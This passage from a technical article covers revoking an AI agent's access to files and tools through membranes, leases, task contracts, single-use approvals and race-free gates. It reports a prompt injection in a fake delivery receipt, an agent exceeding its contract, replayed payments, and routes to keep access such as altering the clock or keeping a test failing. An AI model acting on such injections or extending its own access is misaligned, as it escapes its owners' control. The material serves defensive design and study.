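    enable()  { enabled = true; },
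    disable() { enabled = false; }
  };
  return { wrapper: pass(target, inside, outside), gate };
}
```

The function `pass` takes a value and the direction it is travelling. When the agent calls `wrapper.archive(report)`, the membrane looks up `report` among the wrappers on the agent's side, finds the file it stands for and gives the folder that file. If the folder returned a misplaced wrapper, `pass` would not find it in the table for Alice's side and would wrap it again. The extra layer might confuse the agent, but it would not leak the file.

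The tables are weak maps, which JavaScript gained partly for this purpose. An ordinary table would keep in memory every object that had ever crossed the membrane. A weak map keeps an entry only while the program can still reach its key in some other way. Van Cutsem and Miller explain that this holds even when the stored value refers back to the key, as a wrapper refers back to its object.

The wrapper and the file remain different objects. *Transparent Object Proxies for JavaScript* (Keil, Guria and colleagues, 2015) takes the view that a proxy used for security should not count as identical to its target. Alice's program may hold both, and it must be able to tell which one is safe to give away. The agent sees only wrappers, so it has no unwrapped object to compare them with.

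### Erasing the references

Disabling a membrane leaves every wrapper attached to its object, so, as noted in the 2012 discussion, anyone who keeps a wrapper also keeps the object in memory. JavaScript's designers added `Proxy.revocable` for this case. It returns a proxy and a `revoke` function that makes the proxy drop its references. Van Cutsem argues for this design because only the creator of a proxy can revoke it. A general command that revoked any proxy would let any program cut off any other.

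A membrane that used `Proxy.revocable` would have to save a `revoke` function for each wrapper and call them all. It would still need the flag, because revoking a proxy does not affect a method such as `report.write` that the agent has already stored in a variable.

### Frozen objects and shadow targets

Alice's files have only methods, but JavaScript objects can also have properties that a program can read, list, change or delete. A full membrane has to deal with each of these operations. A proxy has a target and a handler, and the handler contains a function, called a trap, for each operation the programmer wants to intercept. *On the design of the ECMAScript Reflection API* (Van Cutsem and Miller, 2012) states that an operation without a trap goes straight to the target.

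This makes it dangerous to use the real file as the proxy's target. The code above has a trap only for reading a property. If a file stored its folder in a property named `folder`, the agent could ask for that property's description instead of its value:

```js
Object.getOwnPropertyDescriptor(report, "folder").value
```

If the target were the real file, this would return the unwrapped folder. Alice's code avoids the leak by giving every proxy an empty object, `{}`, as its target, so an operation without a trap reaches only that object.

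Some programs need wrappers that look more like the real object, for example because they list its properties or check whether it is frozen. Nobody can add, remove or replace the properties of a frozen object, so a program can read one once, store the value and rely on it from then on. Van Cutsem and Miller (2013), in *Trustworthy Proxies*, wanted this guarantee to hold even when the object is a proxy written by an untrusted party. JavaScript therefore compares the handler's results with the target and throws an error if they break the guarantee.

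A membrane breaks it whenever it wraps the value of a frozen property. Suppose a settings object has a frozen reference to a log file, and `wrap` stands for the membrane's wrapping function:

```js
const settings = Object.freeze({ log: logFile });
const p = new Proxy(settings, {
  get(target, name) { return wrap(target[name]); }
});
p.log;    // throws an error
```

The target guarantees that `log` is always `logFile`, but the handler returned a wrapper, so JavaScript rejects the answer. Bruant complained in 2012 that membranes seemed to face a choice between throwing errors and leaking the real object. He had found the same conflict with prototypes, the objects from which other objects inherit their methods. Van Cutsem replied with a third option, now known as a shadow target. The proxy's target is a stand-in whose properties already hold wrappers:

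```js
const shadow = Object.freeze({ log: wrap(logFile) });
const p = new Proxy(shadow, {
  get(target, name) {
    if (!enabled) throw new Error("disabled");
    return target[name];
  }
});
p.log;                 // a wrapper around the log file
Object.isFrozen(p);    // true
```

JavaScript now compares the answer with the shadow, and the two match. The wrapper looks frozen to the agent and always returns the same value until Alice revokes access.

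Shadow targets take more work to write. A contributor to *Help wanted*, another discussion on the same list, warned that the programmer has to write every trap, because the default behaviour now applies to the stand-in instead of the real object. Shadow targets also use memory. Bruant at first thought that a membrane around a fully frozen set of objects would double the set's memory use. He withdrew this after Van Cutsem pointed out that a membrane creates shadows only for objects that cross it, and that a shadow refers to a large value without copying it.

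An object can also become restricted after the membrane has wrapped it. In *Proxies and preventExtensions*, Vincent and Van Cutsem (2016) discuss a proxy that reports one more property than its target has. This works until someone calls `Object.preventExtensions` on the target, which prevents new properties from being added. After that, listing the proxy's properties throws an error, even though the proxy itself hasn't changed. Van Cutsem knew of no remedy except a shadow target.

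In these cases a careless membrane stops working instead of leaking access. Van Cutsem notes that, for prototypes, a simple membrane that always tries to return a wrapper fails JavaScript's check and leaks nothing. Access leaks through operations that have no trap. The empty stand-in is enough for Alice's files unless the agent's code has to inspect properties, in which case she needs proper shadow targets.

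### What a membrane cannot take back

A comment in Miller's code describes plain data as "irrevocable knowledge". After Alice revokes access, the agent still has the report's text from its last call to `read`, and the runtime may have copied that text into an email or a log. A membrane can stop further reading, but Alice has to decide beforehand which files the agent may read.

Text can also contain a means of access. Suppose a file in the folder contains a database password, or a link that lets anyone who has it edit a document. The membrane treats both as ordinary text. If the agent has another tool that accepts a password or a link, it can use them after Alice has revoked access to the folder. It can also use a file path if the runtime has a separate tool that opens any path. Agents are especially exposed to this because most of their tools return text instead of objects.

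The file system Tahoe-LAFS shows how this can defeat a security guarantee. It spreads encrypted files over many computers, and its capabilities are what its documentation calls "short ASCII strings", which give access to anyone who knows them. A directory has one string for reading and writing and another for reading only. The developers intended read-only access to extend downwards, so that someone with a directory's read-only string could get only read-only strings for the files and directories in it. According to its specification, each directory entry therefore contains both strings for the item, with the read-write string encrypted under a key that only people with write access to the directory have.

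Stefan and Mitchell got around this without breaking any encryption. Suppose Alice has the read-write string for a directory and Bob has the read-only one:

1. Alice creates a file in the directory and pastes the directory's read-write string into it as text.
2. Bob reads the file, as he is allowed to do.
3. Bob copies the string out of the file and can now write to the directory.

They confirmed the attack on TahoeLAFS's public test network. It requires help or carelessness from someone with write access, who could just as easily have emailed Bob the string. Even so, the guarantee fails inside the file system itself. A read-only membrane between objects would have preserved it, because Alice would have had to store a reference in the file, and the membrane would have wrapped that reference when Bob read it. TahoeLAFS cannot do this because it cannot distinguish a capability from other text.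 By contrast, when Stefan and Mitchell ran an automated check on a model of the membrane between true object references, they found no way around it.

Encrypting or filtering secrets would help only with those the programmer had thought of. Alice would be safer keeping passwords and access links out of any folder she gives to an agent. If she can't, she should change them when the grant ends, since the agent may have read them.

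### Two membranes with different ends

An agent may hold several grants at once and pass an object from one into another. Suppose Alice also gives the agent access to an archive, whose `store` method keeps a file and reads it later. The folder grant ends at 10:30 and the archive grant at 12:00:

```js
const a = makeMembrane(folder);     // Alice will end this at 10:30
const b = makeMembrane(archive);    // and this at 12:00
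agent.start(a.wrapper, b.wrapper);

// The agent's runtime:
const report = a.wrapper.open("report");
b.wrapper.store(report);
```

The agent's `report` is a wrapper from the folder's membrane. The archive's membrane has not handled this wrapper before, so it treats it as one of the agent's own objects and puts a second wrapper around it. When the archive reads the report, the call passes through the archive membrane's wrapper, which checks that `b` is enabled, and then through the folder membrane's wrapper, which checks `a`. The call succeeds only if both are enabled. At 11:00 the archive can no longer read the report, although the archive grant has an hour left. To keep the report permanently, the archive has to copy the text before 10:30.

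The result is different if the archive already has its own reference to the report and a method that returns it. The agent can then reach the report through the archive's membrane alone, so it can keep changing the report until 12:00 even though Alice ends the folder grant at 10:30. A reference that crosses both membranes stops working when the first grant ends, but an agent with a separate route through each keeps its access until the second grant ends. Before relying on the 10:30 limit, Alice has to check whether anything in the archive leads back to the folder.

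Separate membranes also fail to recognise each other's wrappers. If the agent gets the report through the archive and passes it to `a.wrapper.archive`, the folder receives a wrapper instead of its own file and finds no match. Alice can avoid this by putting the folder and the archive behind one membrane, but then they share a gate, and access to both has to end at the same time. The es-membrane library can connect more than two groups of objects, and it keeps one record for each object, listing its wrapper in every group. Such a membrane could recognise the report whichever way it came back, and the programmer could still give each group its own flag.

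### Membranes in use

The best-known membranes separate pieces of JavaScript from different sources on one web page. Caja, a Google system from 2008, rewrote untrusted code into a safer subset of JavaScript. It used a membrane to wrap the objects that code could use (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017). Van Cutsem and Miller describe loading third-party code through a wrapped version of `eval`, the function that runs text as a program, so that the code reaches everything outside itself through a wrapper. Yang reports that Mozilla used membranes extensively in Firefox to control access between objects from different websites. In the 2012 discussion, Miller adds that much software would have broken if those wrappers had not preserved identity.

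Salesforce uses a membrane on its platform, where companies build pages from different suppliers' components that all run in the same browser window. Salesforce's *Security Anti-Patterns in Lightning Web Components* (2026) describes Lightning Web Security, the layer that puts each supplier's code in its own sandbox and changes how certain browser functions behave there. The membrane comes from the open-source library near-membrane, which Ecosyste.ms' *near-membrane* entry lists as the library behind Salesforce's Locker service.

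The library's *Isolated Realm Code Execution Design Document* lists, among other threats, that hostile code running next to a membrane could replace a built-in function, such as the `map` that every JavaScript list inherits. Alice's membrane has this weakness because it calls `args.map` on a list that contains the bare file when a file notifies the agent's listener. If the agent could run its own JavaScript in the same environment, it could replace `map` with a function that keeps the file. A model that only requests tool calls cannot do this, but an agent that writes and runs code might. Salesforce's library puts the untrusted code in a hidden browser frame with its own set of built-in functions, and runs a separate copy of the membrane's code on each side.

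This library has a counterpart to Alice's filters, called distortions. A distortion replaces a value as it crosses the membrane, for example by giving the sandbox a restricted version of the function that makes network requests. The design document warns that distortions do not affect what the host's functions do internally. If the sandbox can call a host function that makes network requests, it has some network access regardless of what the distortion blocks. The document lists security guarantees as a non-goal. The membrane protects the host's objects from modification, but developers must supply the access policy.

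These systems are good evidence that membranes can handle large, messy programs, but weaker evidence about temporary access, because they mainly separate code by where it came from. *Observable membrane*, another library Salesforce has used in production, has no way to revoke all its proxies at once, according to its documentation. Anyone who adopts an existing library for time-limited grants should check that it has a gate.

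### The cost in speed

Van Cutsem and Miller timed an early version of proxies in Firefox in 2010. Calling a function through a simple forwarding proxy took 29% longer than calling it directly, reading a property took 87% longer, and listing an object's properties took two and a half times as long. Objects without proxies were hardly affected. These figures come from an unoptimised prototype and exclude the time needed to look objects up in a membrane's tables.

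Experience with Salesforce's membrane is more mixed. Salesforce reports in *How Lightning Web Security Compares to Lightning Locker* that code runs faster than under its older system of wrappers. But it acknowledges in *Understand How LWS Architecture Affects Component Performance* that the newer system can still slow components noticeably, most of all when a program crosses the membrane in a tight loop. In *Very poor performances with TypedArrays*, a bug report about a 3D building viewer, Amoki describes operations on large arrays of numbers that went from about half a second to as much as 50 seconds. The design document describes a way for developers to exempt such arrays from some of the membrane's work, though this weakens isolation.

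This overhead will rarely matter for an agent that calls the model before each tool call. Van Cutsem and Miller's slowest operation took four microseconds, while a language model usually needs a second or more to propose its next action. It matters if the agent writes a program that goes through a large wrapped data set one element at a time. Alice can give such a program a method that returns the whole data set as text in a single crossing of the membrane, but she can't take that text back when the grant ends.

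## Deciding when a grant ends

The caretakers and membranes above stay open until Alice's program uses the gate, and the code doesn't include her 30-minute limit. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on the stored state of AI agents, found that such gaps are common, with many mechanisms for granting and checking permission but almost none for revoking it or letting it lapse.

Alice can choose among five ways to end the grant:

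- **Deadline:** access ends at a fixed time, so Alice knows the latest moment at which the agent can act.
- **Renewal:** access lasts for a few minutes, and Alice's program extends it while the task continues. If the program crashes, access lapses by itself.
- **Number of uses:** access ends after a set number of calls, which limits the damage however fast the agent works.
- **Closure event:** access ends on a trusted signal, such as a test passing. This follows the real length of the task most closely.
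- **Manual revocation:** Alice calls the gate. Only this method can deal with a problem that nobody foresaw, but someone has to notice the problem first.

She can combine them, so that the grant ends at whichever comes first.

### Checking the deadline on every call

Alice starts the agent at 10:00. She could set a timer at the same moment:

```js
setTimeout(() => gate.revoke(), 30 * 60 * 1000);    // 30 minutes
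```

If the timer fails, access stays open. A program that saves its grants and reloads them after a crash may restore the agent's access without restoring the timer. A timer can also fire late, because JavaScript runs one piece of code at a time and cannot interrupt a loop. If the runtime starts a loop of a thousand writes just before 10:30, all the writes may go through before `revoke` runs.

It is safer to store the end time and compare it with the clock on every call:

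```js
function makeTimedCaretaker(target, allowed, minutes, maxMinutes) {
  const last = Date.now() + maxMinutes * 60000;
  let end = Math.min(Date.now() + minutes * 60000, last);
  function check() {
    if (!(Date.now() < end)) target = null;
    if (target === null) throw new Error("grant ended");
  }
  const caretaker = new Proxy({}, {
    get(_, method) {
      return (...args) => {
        check();
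        if (!allowed.includes(method)) throw new Error("not allowed");
        return target[method](...args);
      };
    }
  });
  const gate = {
    renew() {
      check();
      end = Math.min(Date.now() + minutes * 60000, last);
    },
    revoke() { target = null; }
  };
  return { caretaker, gate };
}
```

Setting both numbers to 30 gives a plain 30-minute deadline. A late call makes the caretaker erase its reference to the file, so setting the clock back afterwards can't revive the grant. The condition `!(Date.now() < end)` guards against NaN, which `end` becomes if someone leaves out the number of minutes. With `Date.now() >= end` instead, the grant would then stay open forever. A timer is still useful for cleanup, such as removing an expired tool from the model's list.

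*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) formally requires the same check for agents. A lease (a time-limited grant) must be valid at the moment of each protected action, and a single lease must cover the whole action. Suppose one grant lets an agent read the payroll and another lets it write to a public report. Neither grant permits a single tool call that copies the payroll into the report. The agent could still read under one grant and write under the other in two calls, so Alice has to consider what her grants allow together.

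The deadline is only as reliable as the clock used to check it. If the agent has a command shell that can change the system time, it can extend its own grant.

### Renewing short periods

Gray and Cheriton introduced the idea of a lease in *Leases* (1989), while working on V, a distributed operating system at Stanford. Workstations in V kept local copies of files from a central server, which had to keep them from using outdated copies. They defined a lease as something that "gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period of time". While a workstation held a lease on a file, the server would not let anyone change the file without that workstation's approval. If the workstation crashed, the server allowed the change once the lease ran out.

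Short leases reduce this wait but need more frequent renewal. Gray and Cheriton worked out the cost. Suppose a workstation reads a file *R* times per second on average, and a lease lasts *t* seconds. The workstation renews only when it needs the file after the lease has expired. Each renewal then covers the read that prompted it and about *Rt* more, so the renewal traffic, as a share of what it would be if the workstation asked the server at every read, is

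1 / (1 + *Rt*).

In V, *R* was 0.864, so a ten-second lease cut this traffic to about 10%. Total server traffic was then only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. The same formula suggests that renewal would add little overhead for Alice. If her agent makes two calls a minute under five-minute leases, it needs one renewal for every 11 calls.

In V, Gray and Cheriton relied on each workstation to stop using its copy when the lease expired, and warned that a workstation with a slow clock might keep using it too long. Alice cannot rely on the agent to stop, so her caretaker enforces the end of the grant.

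Alice also has to decide what justifies a renewal. Gray and Cheriton point out that a client which renews ahead of time keeps renewing while idle. If the agent's runtime called `renew` every four minutes, a five-minute lease would become a 30-minute one. Alice's program should therefore call `renew` only when something other than the model's request shows that the task is continuing. The `maxMinutes` limit applies even if this check is wrong.

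Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, uses renewal to stop agents that other agents have started. In one example, a coding agent starts 50 sub-agents and gives each a token that is valid for an hour. The operator notices a problem and shuts down the parent, but the sub-agents continue changing and deploying code until their tokens expire. In Deochake's design, the parent signs a short message every ten seconds, and services refuse any sub-agent that cannot show a recent one. When the parent stops, its sub-agents lose access within 40 seconds, even if no revocation message reaches them. However, a broken network connection has the same effect, so a sub-agent can lose access in the middle of legitimate work.

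The right length also depends on what the agent could do. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose dividing 60 minutes by a weight for each kind of access. Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3, so an agent may read for up to 60 minutes at a time but write for only 20. Each minute of access also uses up part of the agent's budget, and the agent can stop this by giving the access back early.

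In Parkinson and colleagues' worked example, an agent fixing a failing build spends six minutes reading the code, asks for write access, makes the fix in another six minutes, and then gives up both read and write access. This costs 93 units. Asking for both for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240. The example is a simulation with invented settings, and they leave open whether models would respond to such costs. They also point out that a disclosure can take seconds, so even a short lease is too long for an action that nobody can undo. Alice should therefore approve each use of `publish` separately.

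### An eight-minute task

Suppose Alice's agent finishes updating the report at 10:08. The three automatic methods based on time or completion leave different amounts of unneeded access:

| How the grant ends | Access ends | Unneeded access | What can end it too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute deadline | 10:30 | 22 minutes | The task takes longer than expected |
| Five-minute leases, renewed at 10:05 | 10:10 | 2 minutes | Alice's program fails to renew |
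| Closure when the task is complete | 10:08 | None | The signal comes before the work is finished |

With five-minute leases, unneeded access lasts at most five minutes after the last renewal. Closing the grant on completion can end access sooner, but it requires a signal that reliably shows the task is complete. Suppose Alice's program ends the grant when the figures in the report add up. They add up at 10:06, but the agent still has to write a summary. Its next call fails, and it has to ask Alice for access again. If she is at lunch, the agent may take an hour to finish the last two minutes of work.

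Frequent requests also make people careless. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking too often leads to fatigue and to broad approvals that the system saves, while asking too rarely leaves old access in place. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. If Alice approves nearly every request, a grant that ends early takes up her time and gives her little protection.

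An agent can also accumulate unneeded access before a task with several steps ends. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this by adding up the unneeded permissions at each step. For example, an agent might read a file, change a setting and send a message, with each step needing a different permission. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, two are unneeded at every step, for a total of 6. If it gets each permission when needed but keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If it holds each permission only during the step that needs it, the total is 0.

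Across 12 invented workflows of four to seven steps, the averages were 26, 13 and 0. Granting permissions one at a time instead of at the start removed only the access that came too early. The access left over after a permission's last use came to 13 either way.

Yu and colleagues then gave one email task to Qwen2 7B, a small and now old model. After the agent sent an approved message, it received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another to an outside address. It tried to do so in every run. It succeeded in all nine runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had ended with the step. It finished its real task every time. Repeated runs went the same way, so they amount to one example. The experimenters also supplied the exact permission for each step, which a working system would have to determine for itself.

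### PORTICO: ending a grant when the reason for it ends

PORTICO, the system that Santos-Grueiro built to study lingering authority in coding agents, gets this information from a task contract. Someone writes the contract before the agent starts. It lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later, which events end each later grant, and what it may never do. A simplified contract for Alice's task might look like this:

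```
from the start:   report: read, write
on request:       budget: read
                  ends when: the figures check passes
never:            payroll: read, write
                  report: publish
```

Santos-Grueiro uses the example of a coding agent that has to add an optional timeout to one file, `src/api.py`, and carry the change into another, `src/serialization.py`. It starts with access to the first file, a test for it and the command that runs the test. PORTICO stands between the model and its tools, and the agent gets access to `src/serialization.py` as follows:

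1. **Request.** The model asks for access to the file. It can only select a rule that is already in the contract. When it tries to read some packaging notes, PORTICO refuses because no rule covers them.
2. **Grant.** PORTICO creates handles for reading and writing the file and shows them to the model at its next step. A handle is an opaque identifier that a tool server looks up in its own table to find the object and the live grant behind it. Creating the handles does not open the file.
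3. **Invoke.** The model uses the handles to read and edit the file, and PORTICO checks each call against the grant.

PORTICO closes the grant when the tests pass. It removes the handles from the model's list of tools and refuses any later call that uses one. The file's name may still be in the conversation, but the name alone gives no access.

Each handle works for only one grant. If the agent needs the file again, it needs a new grant and new handles. The old handles remain useless, whereas old copies of a caretaker work again if Alice re-enables it.

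PORTICO accepts only some events as reasons to close a grant:

| Event | Can it close a grant? |
|---|---|
| A test passes in a process that PORTICO started | Yes |
| The program running the workflow marks a step as complete or moves to a new phase | Yes |
| An authenticated person revokes the grant | Yes |
| The model writes that it has finished | No |

An agent's own claims cannot extend or reopen a grant. An agent following an attacker's instructions has no reason to report that it has finished, so a system that relied on that report would leave access open when closing it mattered most. Parkinson and colleagues let an agent give up access voluntarily. This is reasonable as long as the grant also ends without the agent's help, because giving up access can only reduce what the agent holds.

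A grant that ends on a trusted event also needs a deadline, because the event may never arrive. For example, if a grant ends when a test passes, an agent that can edit the code under test can keep the test failing, by mistake or because of an injected instruction, and so keep its grant open.

### What closure prevented in the tests

To isolate the effect of closing grants, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same access at the same moments but never revoked it. In the test tasks, the agent tried to reuse a temporary grant after it should have ended. Both versions completed all ten runs, but PORTICO rejected the reuse every time, while the non-revoking version allowed it every time.

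Another test checked whether old access could still be used to make changes. In six cases, a script used a grant once and then tried to write to a file through the old handle. PORTICO blocked all six writes, while the non-revoking version allowed all six. The results were the same when the model Qwen3-Coder 30B made the calls itself, in six cases that covered file changes, changes to version-control data and network requests.

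The design nearly guarantees these results, since a system that never revokes access will accept an old handle. They confirm that PORTICO's closure works and that it did not stop the agent from finishing in the ten-run comparison. They do not show how often an agent would misuse leftover access in practice.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether it helps to hide unavailable tools from the model, by comparing PORTICO with a version that enforced the same grants and closures but still showed the model a broad set of actions. Neither version carried out a forbidden action in 20 runs. The evidence that the model proposes fewer forbidden actions when it is shown fewer options is weak. PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden proposals and the broader version blocked 84, but in a second check on eight other tasks, PORTICO blocked 48 and the broader version 39. The case for closing grants does not depend on this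 effect.

### What closure cost

On 37 controlled coding tasks, each run five times, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 of 185 with a fixed list of permitted tools. All runs with PORTICO stayed within their contracts, compared with 92% of runs with the fixed list. When Santos-Grueiro turned off requests for further access, the agent completed only 21% of the runs, so a narrow starting grant is practical only if the agent can ask for more access.

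The main test on real software used 14 contracts for Python projects such as Flask and Requests. The agent completed all 14 tasks within the contract under PORTICO and under the other five arrangements, including full access. This shows that PORTICO can handle real projects, but not that it made them safer.

Closing a grant too early can stop an agent from finishing its task. In supplementary runs on real projects, covering 42 combinations of a contract and a model, the agent succeeded in 31 with PORTICO and in all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a grant before the agent had finished with it, some gave the agent no way to regain access, and some models did not ask for a new grant. Santos-Grueiro recommends reopening access only after a new trusted event, such as a person's approval or the start of another phase. Alice could also end the grant when she accepts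 the finished report, instead of when the figures add up, so that the agent could write its summary without asking her again.

Three stronger commercial models each attempted three tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed all three with PORTICO and with the non-revoking version. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed one of three with each, so closure did not cause its failures. With full access, all three models finished every task, but GPT-5.5 went outside the contract in two of its three runs. Nine runs with PORTICO are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that models other than Qwen can use the request procedure.

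In the main coding tests and the real-project tests, PORTICO used a hand-written contract to decide what to block, and the scorer used the same contract to decide what counted as a violation. PORTICO's score of zero violations therefore shows that it enforced the contract, but not that the contract was right. If Alice's contract mistakenly let the agent request the payroll, PORTICO would grant the request and the scorer would count no violation. The tests of forbidden actions through old handles are stronger in this respect because they used separate scoring files that PORTICO never read. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

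### Limiting the number of uses

Deadlines and closure events do not limit how many calls an agent can make before they take effect. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, considers credentials that a service still accepts after their owner has revoked them, because the service does not check with the issuer on each call. If an agent makes *v* calls per second and the credential has *T* seconds left, it can make *vT* unauthorised calls. A credential that needs renewal after *n* calls allows at most *n* such calls, however fast the agent is.

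In Parakhin's simulation, an agent made 100 calls per unit of time with a credential that lasted 60 units. It made 6,000 calls after revocation, compared with 50 when the credential was limited to 50 calls. Both figures follow from the settings, so the simulation illustrates the formula without adding evidence for it.

Alice's caretaker checks its state at every call, so no new call can start after she revokes access. A limit on uses helps before then, when she may not have noticed a problem. An agent that makes ten calls a second can make 600 in the minute it takes her to read a suspicious sentence and revoke access. The limit should depend on the action, since 50 reads may be harmless but one payment to the wrong account is not. For payments and other serious actions, the natural limit is one use per approval.

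### When one approval pays twice

A single-use token seems to guarantee this, but Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, show how it can fail. A user confirms a transfer of $500:

1. The system issues a single-use token, and the agent uses it to make the transfer.
2. The bank makes the transfer, but its reply gets lost.
3. The agent cannot tell whether the transfer happened, so it asks to make it again.
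4. The system sees that the old token is spent and issues a new one.
5. The agent uses the new token, and the bank transfers another $500.

The agent used the user's approval twice, even though nobody used a token twice. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay. It can happen when an agent retries a request, or repeats one after revising its plan, restarting, or handing the job to another agent.

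The CapLease system keeps a permanent record of each approval. The record lists the user, the exact action with all its arguments, the specific confirmation the user gave, and the number of permitted uses. If the agent asks again under the same confirmation, CapLease returns the existing record instead of creating another. A user who wants to send a second $500 has to confirm again.

Each permitted use goes through three states:

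- **Issued:** the user has approved the transfer, but no program has started it. Revocation at this point cancels it.
- **Prepared:** one program has claimed the transfer and received a fixed key for it. If two programs try to claim it at once, only one succeeds.
- **Committed:** the bank has returned a receipt with the same key.

When the reply is lost, the record stays in the prepared state. The agent's next attempt uses the same key, so the bank can recognise the transfer and return the original result without paying again. CapLease can guarantee that it approves a transfer once, but a bank that ignores the key may still carry out the transfer twice.

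Xu and colleagues ran agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, three times each, which made 10,152 runs. The agents made an equivalent second request in 4,036 of them, or 39.8%:

| What happened after the first attempt | Runs with an equivalent request |
|---|---|
| The reply got lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
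| Another agent took over, or the agent restarted | 24% |

A system that tracked only tokens issued a new one for every such request, while CapLease issued none and still allowed every legitimate first action. Every run included an uncertain outcome, so the 39.8% figure doesn't estimate how often agents repeat actions in ordinary use. But lost replies and timeouts are common enough on networks that a payment tool has to handle them.

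CapLease has to recognise when two requests mean the same thing. An agent might write an amount as "500" once and "$500.00" the next time. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent requests that CapLease failed to recognise from 13.9% to 0.9%, without wrongly matching any of the 324 pairs of requests that had different effects. CapLease also depends on a correct description of each tool. When Xu and colleagues deliberately labelled tools with side effects as read-only, 97% of the unsafe requests in their security tests got through.

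They built a second system, Server Ledger, that kept the same records on a server and gave the agent's program a reference to them instead of a signed token containing the terms. It prevented repeated use just as well, so the protection comes from the lasting record, not the token's design. Alice's program already holds the caretaker and the gate, so she only needs to add a table of approvals that survives a restart.

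Alice's record for `publish` also needs a fingerprint of the approved text, so that her program can refuse to publish if the report no longer matches it. The method takes no arguments, so without the fingerprint, an approval to publish the report would also cover anything the agent wrote in it afterwards. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In five of them, an approval had stayed in force after the facts behind it changed, for example after a script was rewritten.

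## Making revocation take effect before a pending action

Alice's caretaker blocks any call that starts after she revokes access, but a call that has already passed the check may still change the report. If she revokes access just as the agent asks to publish, whether the report goes out depends on which happens first.

### How a call gets past the check

In Alice's JavaScript caretaker, the line that checks the flag comes directly before the line that forwards the call. JavaScript runs one piece of code at a time, so `gate.disable()` can't run between them. Suppose Alice moves the flag to a database so that several servers can share it. The caretaker then has to ask for the flag's value and wait for a reply:

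```js
return async (...args) => {
  const enabled = await flag.isEnabled();    // may be out of date on arrival
  if (!enabled) throw new Error("disabled");
  return target[method](...args);
};
```

If Alice revokes access while the reply is on its way, the caretaker receives the old value and forwards the call. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the program checks a fact at one moment and relies on it later.

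Murray found this flaw in 2008 in *Analysing Object-Capability Security*, using a model checker, a program that explores every state a small model of a system can reach. When he modelled a revocable membrane in an operating system that runs every object as a separate process, the checker found a sequence of events in which a call got through after the gate had finished revoking access. No call got through after revocation when he modelled the membrane in a single-threaded programming language, where only one object is active at a time.

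Stefan and Mitchell confirmed this in 2011 with a different model checker, Murϕ. To represent a sequential program, they allowed only one message to travel at a time, and Murϕ found no violation. To represent a concurrent system, they allowed several messages at once. Murϕ then produced a violation in six steps, which look like this with Alice's objects:

1. The agent calls the caretaker.
2. The caretaker asks the flag object whether access is on.
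3. The flag object returns "true".
4. Alice calls the gate, which sets the flag to false.
5. The gate confirms to Alice that the flag has changed.
6. The caretaker forwards the agent's call to the file.

At step 5, Alice has good reason to think the agent's access is over. Stefan and Mitchell reproduced the attack in working code in the language E, with the file, the gate and the caretaker in three separate processes. The attack works in the part of E that sends messages between processes without waiting for replies, but it does not extend to the full language, where objects in the same process can call one another directly.

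### Keeping the flag and the forwarding together

Stefan and Mitchell's repair puts the flag and the forwarding in one object, which they call a forwarding gate:

```js
let enabled = true;
const forwardingGate = {
  disable() { enabled = false; },
  forward(method, args) {
    if (!enabled) throw new Error("disabled");
    return target[method](...args);
  }
};
```

The agent still holds only a caretaker, which passes each call to `forward`. The forwarding gate handles one message at a time, so it processes Alice's `disable` either before or after each call. The model checker Murϕ explored 13,720,000 states of this design without finding a violation. The model was small and had a fixed set of objects, so the result is strong evidence for the pattern but doesn't cover every program that uses it.

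Alice's original caretaker already has this property. If she needs to share a grant between servers, she should send all calls through one server that holds the flag, instead of letting each server fetch the flag's value.

The repair does not guarantee that Alice's message arrives promptly. Murϕ found another sequence that Murray's analysis had missed, where Alice sends her revocation first but the flag object handles it last. An agent could cause this by flooding the network with calls, so that the revocation waits behind them. Stefan and Mitchell's remedy is to make Alice and the forwarding gate a single object, which leaves no message to delay. If that is impractical, Alice can limit the agent's rate of calls and send revocations over a separate connection. A deadline that the caretaker checks against its own clock also helps, since it needs no message.

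### Calls that are already under way

Stefan and Mitchell's test covers only messages that the forwarder sends after the flag changes. If the file is on another server, a write that the caretaker forwarded just before Alice revoked access may arrive afterward. A large job may also keep making changes for minutes after passing a single check.

Cancelling the job as well as revoking access may still not stop it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to tool servers. Under its rules, a cancellation may arrive after the server has finished the work, and the client should ignore any response that comes later. A client that does so could discard the message confirming that the report was sent.

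For long jobs, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension requires the server to acknowledge a cancellation, but "a server is not obligated to actually stop the work". A cancelled job may still end with the status "completed". The client may stop tracking the job as soon as it requests cancellation, but Alice's program should keep checking the status until the job ends, so that she learns what it did.

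Whether a cancelled job stops promptly can depend on the tool's own code. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across cloud servers and devices, reports an experiment with a job that wrote twelve records, one every 200 milliseconds, and was cancelled after the third. When the job checked for cancellation before each write, it stopped at three records in every run. Without those checks, it wrote all twelve, including eight or nine after the system had responded to the cancellation. If Alice's agent starts a job that updates many files, the job should therefore check the gate before updating each one.

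Agent runtimes can lose track of running commands too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues 30 design decisions for these programs. One failure it lists occurs when a runtime discards a model's reply after starting a command from it. The command keeps running under an identifier the model never received. In scripted tests, Joshi's own runtime started no new tools after a stop, but it failed the wider checklist item on making a stop take effect everywhere.

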